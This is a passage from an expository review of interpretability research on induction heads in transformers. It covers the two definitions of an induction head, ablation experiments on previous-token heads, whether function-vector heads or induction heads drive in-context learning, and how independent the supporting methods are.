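Redwood concluded that the strict explanation was "quite incorrect". Redwood also described the experiment to some of the people who wrote the 2022 paper on induction heads and asked them to guess the score. Their guesses were roughly right. This is only an informal report, but it suggests that they never thought their simple account was complete.

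The result changed how Nanda saw one claim in the 2021 paper. On AXRP, Filan asked him why small two-layer models often use only K-composition, and Nanda replied that this claim was "probably just wrong". He gave the example of a headline, "Red cat found in Berkeley", that appears again just before the main text. It is much easier to predict what comes next from a repeated "Red cat found in" than from a repeated "in" alone. Using the longer match requires Q-composition, because the query has to include the words before "in".

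Nanda hadn't checked Redwood's results, and he noted that the two groups had studied different models. Still, Olah's correction to the composition diagram also revealed an extra first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens. Both findings suggest that induction heads often match more than one token. Nanda still considered the strict circuit correct and important, but thought it described only part of what these heads do.

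### Two definitions of an induction head

Redwood's result is a problem only for a definition that includes the mechanism. *Some common confusion about induction heads*, a post by someone who had done six months of interpretability research at Redwood, distinguishes two definitions that people often confuse. The behavioural definition, from Olsson and colleagues, requires a head to pass their test of attending and copying on repeated random tokens. The mechanistic definition, from the 2021 paper, also requires a previous-token head to supply the keys.

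A head can easily satisfy the behavioural definition without satisfying the mechanistic one. For example, a head that uses the position-based algorithm passes the behavioural test, but Q-composition determines where it attends. Its keys need to contain only positions, so removing every previous-token head would not affect it. An induction head in the one-layer model with smeared keys is an even simpler example, because that model has no earlier layer that could contain a previous-token head.

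Repeated random tokens also can't show how many tokens a head needs to match. The whole sequence repeats, so after the first couple of positions, a head that needs three matching tokens attends to the same place as a head that needs one. To tell them apart, researchers would need a text in which the current token recurs after different tokens.

The behavioural test also doesn't show what a head does in ordinary text. The post's author suspects that some heads do complicated things with natural language and fall back on induction when the tokens are random and there is nothing else to use. In a well-known circuit that tracks names in sentences, four heads score in the top 10% on both attending and copying, but two of them move names to the output while the other two mainly pass information to later heads. The test may therefore group together heads that do different jobs. The author also reports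 heads in a small version of GPT-2 that depend heavily on distant context but score low on random tokens, so the test may miss relatives of induction heads too.

The distinction matters most for large models, where the evidence is mainly behavioural. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that the mechanism becomes more complex in larger models but keeps the same core principle, in which context moves between layers and heads use it to retrieve tokens by matching repeated sequences. This claim is much weaker than the one from 2021, since both the head that works by positions and a head that matches ten tokens would satisfy it. The post on definitions is more cautious, and says it would be far too optimistic to explain a head in layer 28 of a large model from its response to random tokens.

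### Switching off the previous-token heads

Elhage and colleagues inferred from the weights that induction heads rely on a previous-token head. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues tested this more directly in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024). Their two-layer attention-only model receives two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, then one of the characters again, and has to give that character's label. The labels change from one sequence to the next, so the model can succeed only by using the labels given earlier in the sequence.

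The researchers found three previous-token heads among the eight in the first layer. They removed either these three or the other five, each time restoring either the second layer's attention patterns or its value vectors to their original state. This shows whether the missing heads mattered for anything besides where the second layer attends, in the first case, or what information it moves, in the second.

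| First-layer heads removed | Accuracy with attention patterns restored | Accuracy with values restored |
|---|---|---|
| The three previous-token heads | 99.85% | 69.87% |
| The other five heads | 34.27% | 99.32% |

Removing the previous-token heads often makes the second layer attend to the wrong place, but restoring its normal attention reverses almost all of the effect. The shifted-keys explanation implies this result, although the test doesn't separate keys from queries. The other five heads matter mainly because they change the information that the second layer moves, so this model depends heavily on V-composition, which hardly mattered in the 2021 model. The difference may come from the task, since this model reads images and labels instead of text.

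Singh and colleagues also found more redundancy than would be expected if one previous-token head supplied all the induction heads. Each of the three previous-token heads could support at least one strong induction head. The strongest induction head reached about 98% accuracy on its own, and so did the remaining heads without it. Removing any one of the weaker heads made almost no difference. A researcher who only removed heads one at a time might have concluded that most of them did nothing.

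To see how the circuit forms, the researchers used a technique they call clamping, which holds part of the computation at its ideal values throughout training while the rest develops. When they supplied perfect attention, the model learned to copy gradually, without the usual sudden jump. They concluded that the jump comes from three parts developing together: moving information about the previous token forward, matching the query to it, and copying the answer. Adding more characters to tell apart delayed only the matching, and adding more labels delayed only the copying.

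That result gives the framework support that the 2021 paper couldn't. Elhage and colleagues separated the QK circuit from the OV circuit because the algebra allowed it. A change in the data can delay one circuit without affecting the other, so the separation also helps to explain how models learn.

### Do induction heads drive in-context learning?

The hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning has needed more revision, partly because "in-context learning" has two meanings. Olsson and colleagues used it for the fall in loss between an early and a late token. Many researchers use it for few-shot learning, in which a prompt contains several solved examples, such as words paired with their opposites, and the model has to solve another.

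Few-shot learning appears to depend more on function-vector heads than on induction heads. A function-vector head's output represents the task that the examples demonstrate. When researchers add that output to a model that has seen no useful examples, the model often performs the task anyway. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two kinds of head in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The top 2% of heads of each kind did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5–15% in the rest. Even so, a typical function-vector head scored higher on induction than 90–95% of all heads.

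Because of this correlation, removing induction heads may also remove heads that encode the task. Yin and Steinhardt removed up to 20% of the heads at a time and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Removing induction heads lowered accuracy more than removing random heads. But when the researchers spared the top function-vector heads, this difference nearly disappeared in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy a lot.

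The result was reversed on Olsson and colleagues' measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected the fall in loss more than function-vector heads did, though the difference shrank as models grew. The 2022 hypothesis may therefore still be roughly right about the quantity Olsson and colleagues measured, but wrong about what many readers took it to mean. The control is also severe. It spares heads with high function-vector scores, so if such a head solves few-shot tasks partly by induction, the comparison leaves out that contribution. The experiment shows that large models can do without their purer induction heads on these tasks, but not that induction plays no part.

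Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction is a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. In the seven models they followed through training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had scored high on induction earlier, and no heads changed from function-vector to induction.

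*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) casts some doubt on the role of induction heads in in-context learning. It trained models without counting the loss on any token that an induction circuit could have predicted, which removed most of the reward for copying. The models developed fewer and weaker induction heads, without the usual sudden change, yet they could still learn tasks whose answers don't appear in the prompt. The induction heads that did form may still have helped, but a sudden burst of them evidently isn't necessary.

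Copying also involves more than one kind of head. Feucht and colleagues studied four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters and ranked heads by causal effect. They took a head's output from a prompt with a repeated sequence, inserted it into a prompt where the repetition was broken, and measured whether the right continuation became more likely. They classed a head as a token copier if it made the next random token more likely, and as a concept copier if it made the *second* token of a familiar word more likely before the model had produced the first, which suggests that the head carries the whole word.

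In Llama-2-7b, removing the top token copiers ruined the copying of nonsense but left translation and synonyms intact, while removing concept copiers did roughly the reverse. With 32 token copiers removed, the model paraphrased a passage that it would otherwise have repeated word for word. Llama-3-8b, with the same number removed, rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent single line. The researchers also took the concept copiers' outputs from a prompt that translated "child" from Spanish to Italian and inserted them into a prompt that translated a different word from Japanese to Chinese. The model then gave the Chinese word for "child". In the fourth model, Pythia-6.9b, removing token copiers separated the two kinds of copying less clearly.

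How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how it was built. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compares conventional models with models that start training with few layers and gain more by duplicating them, and with models that run the same block of layers several times. In the main comparison, at around 3 billion parameters, removing the heads with the highest induction scores hurt both alternatives more than the conventional model, on few-shot tasks and on late-token loss. Function-vector heads still mattered. Yin and Steinhardt's ranking may therefore describe transformers trained in the standard way better than transformers in general.

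### How independent are these methods?

Hacking's argument from coincidence applies here only if these methods are unlikely to produce the same error. If all the tests of induction heads depended on the circuits framework being right, their agreement would add little evidence for the concept.

The later tests all divide models into attention heads, but that division comes from the published architecture, not the framework. The tests by Redwood and by Singh's group are still not fully independent of the framework, because both treat a head's attention separately from the information it moves. Redwood also cited the 2021 paper for combining the value and output matrices into one unit.

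But borrowing a decomposition doesn't guarantee a favourable result. Redwood's rewritten model computes exactly what the original does, so the rewriting adds no empirical assumption that could be false. The researchers tested which routes mattered, and the strict explanation did badly. Because this kind of test counted against the 2021 account, its support for the refined version is some evidence for that version. Singh's group likewise confirmed what previous-token heads do, and in the same experiment found V-composition, which the earlier work gave them little reason to expect.

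Other measures rely less on the concept itself. Feucht and colleagues ranked token-copying heads by their effect on the output, without looking at where the heads attend. In Llama-2-7b, this ranking had a correlation of 0.63 with attention to the next token on random sequences. The agreement is far from perfect, but there would be no reason to expect any correlation if induction heads were only a visual pattern in attention plots. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* goes further by changing only which tokens count in training. This reduced the reward for copying, and induction heads became fewer and weaker, as expected if their function is to copy. The researchers still used the concept to decide which tokens to leave out and which heads to count afterwards.

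Together, these methods make it very unlikely that the behaviour is an artefact, and they support the idea that different parts of the circuit do the matching and the copying. They give much less support to the details that made the 2021 circuit simple: one matching token, one previous-token head and one kind of composition.

The later tests could also all miss the same thing, because an exact decomposition can still divide a model in an unhelpful way. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports heads with induction scores of at least 0.869 in all eight small models tested, against about 0.011 expected by chance. But removing the MLP layer next to the strongest induction head reduced in-context copying at least as much as removing the head itself. In the smallest model, the copying score fell by 2.16 without the MLP and by 1.41 without the head. The comparison is uneven, since an MLP is a whole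 layer and a head is only a fraction of one. Still, researchers who search only among heads will credit heads with anything that heads and MLPs do together.
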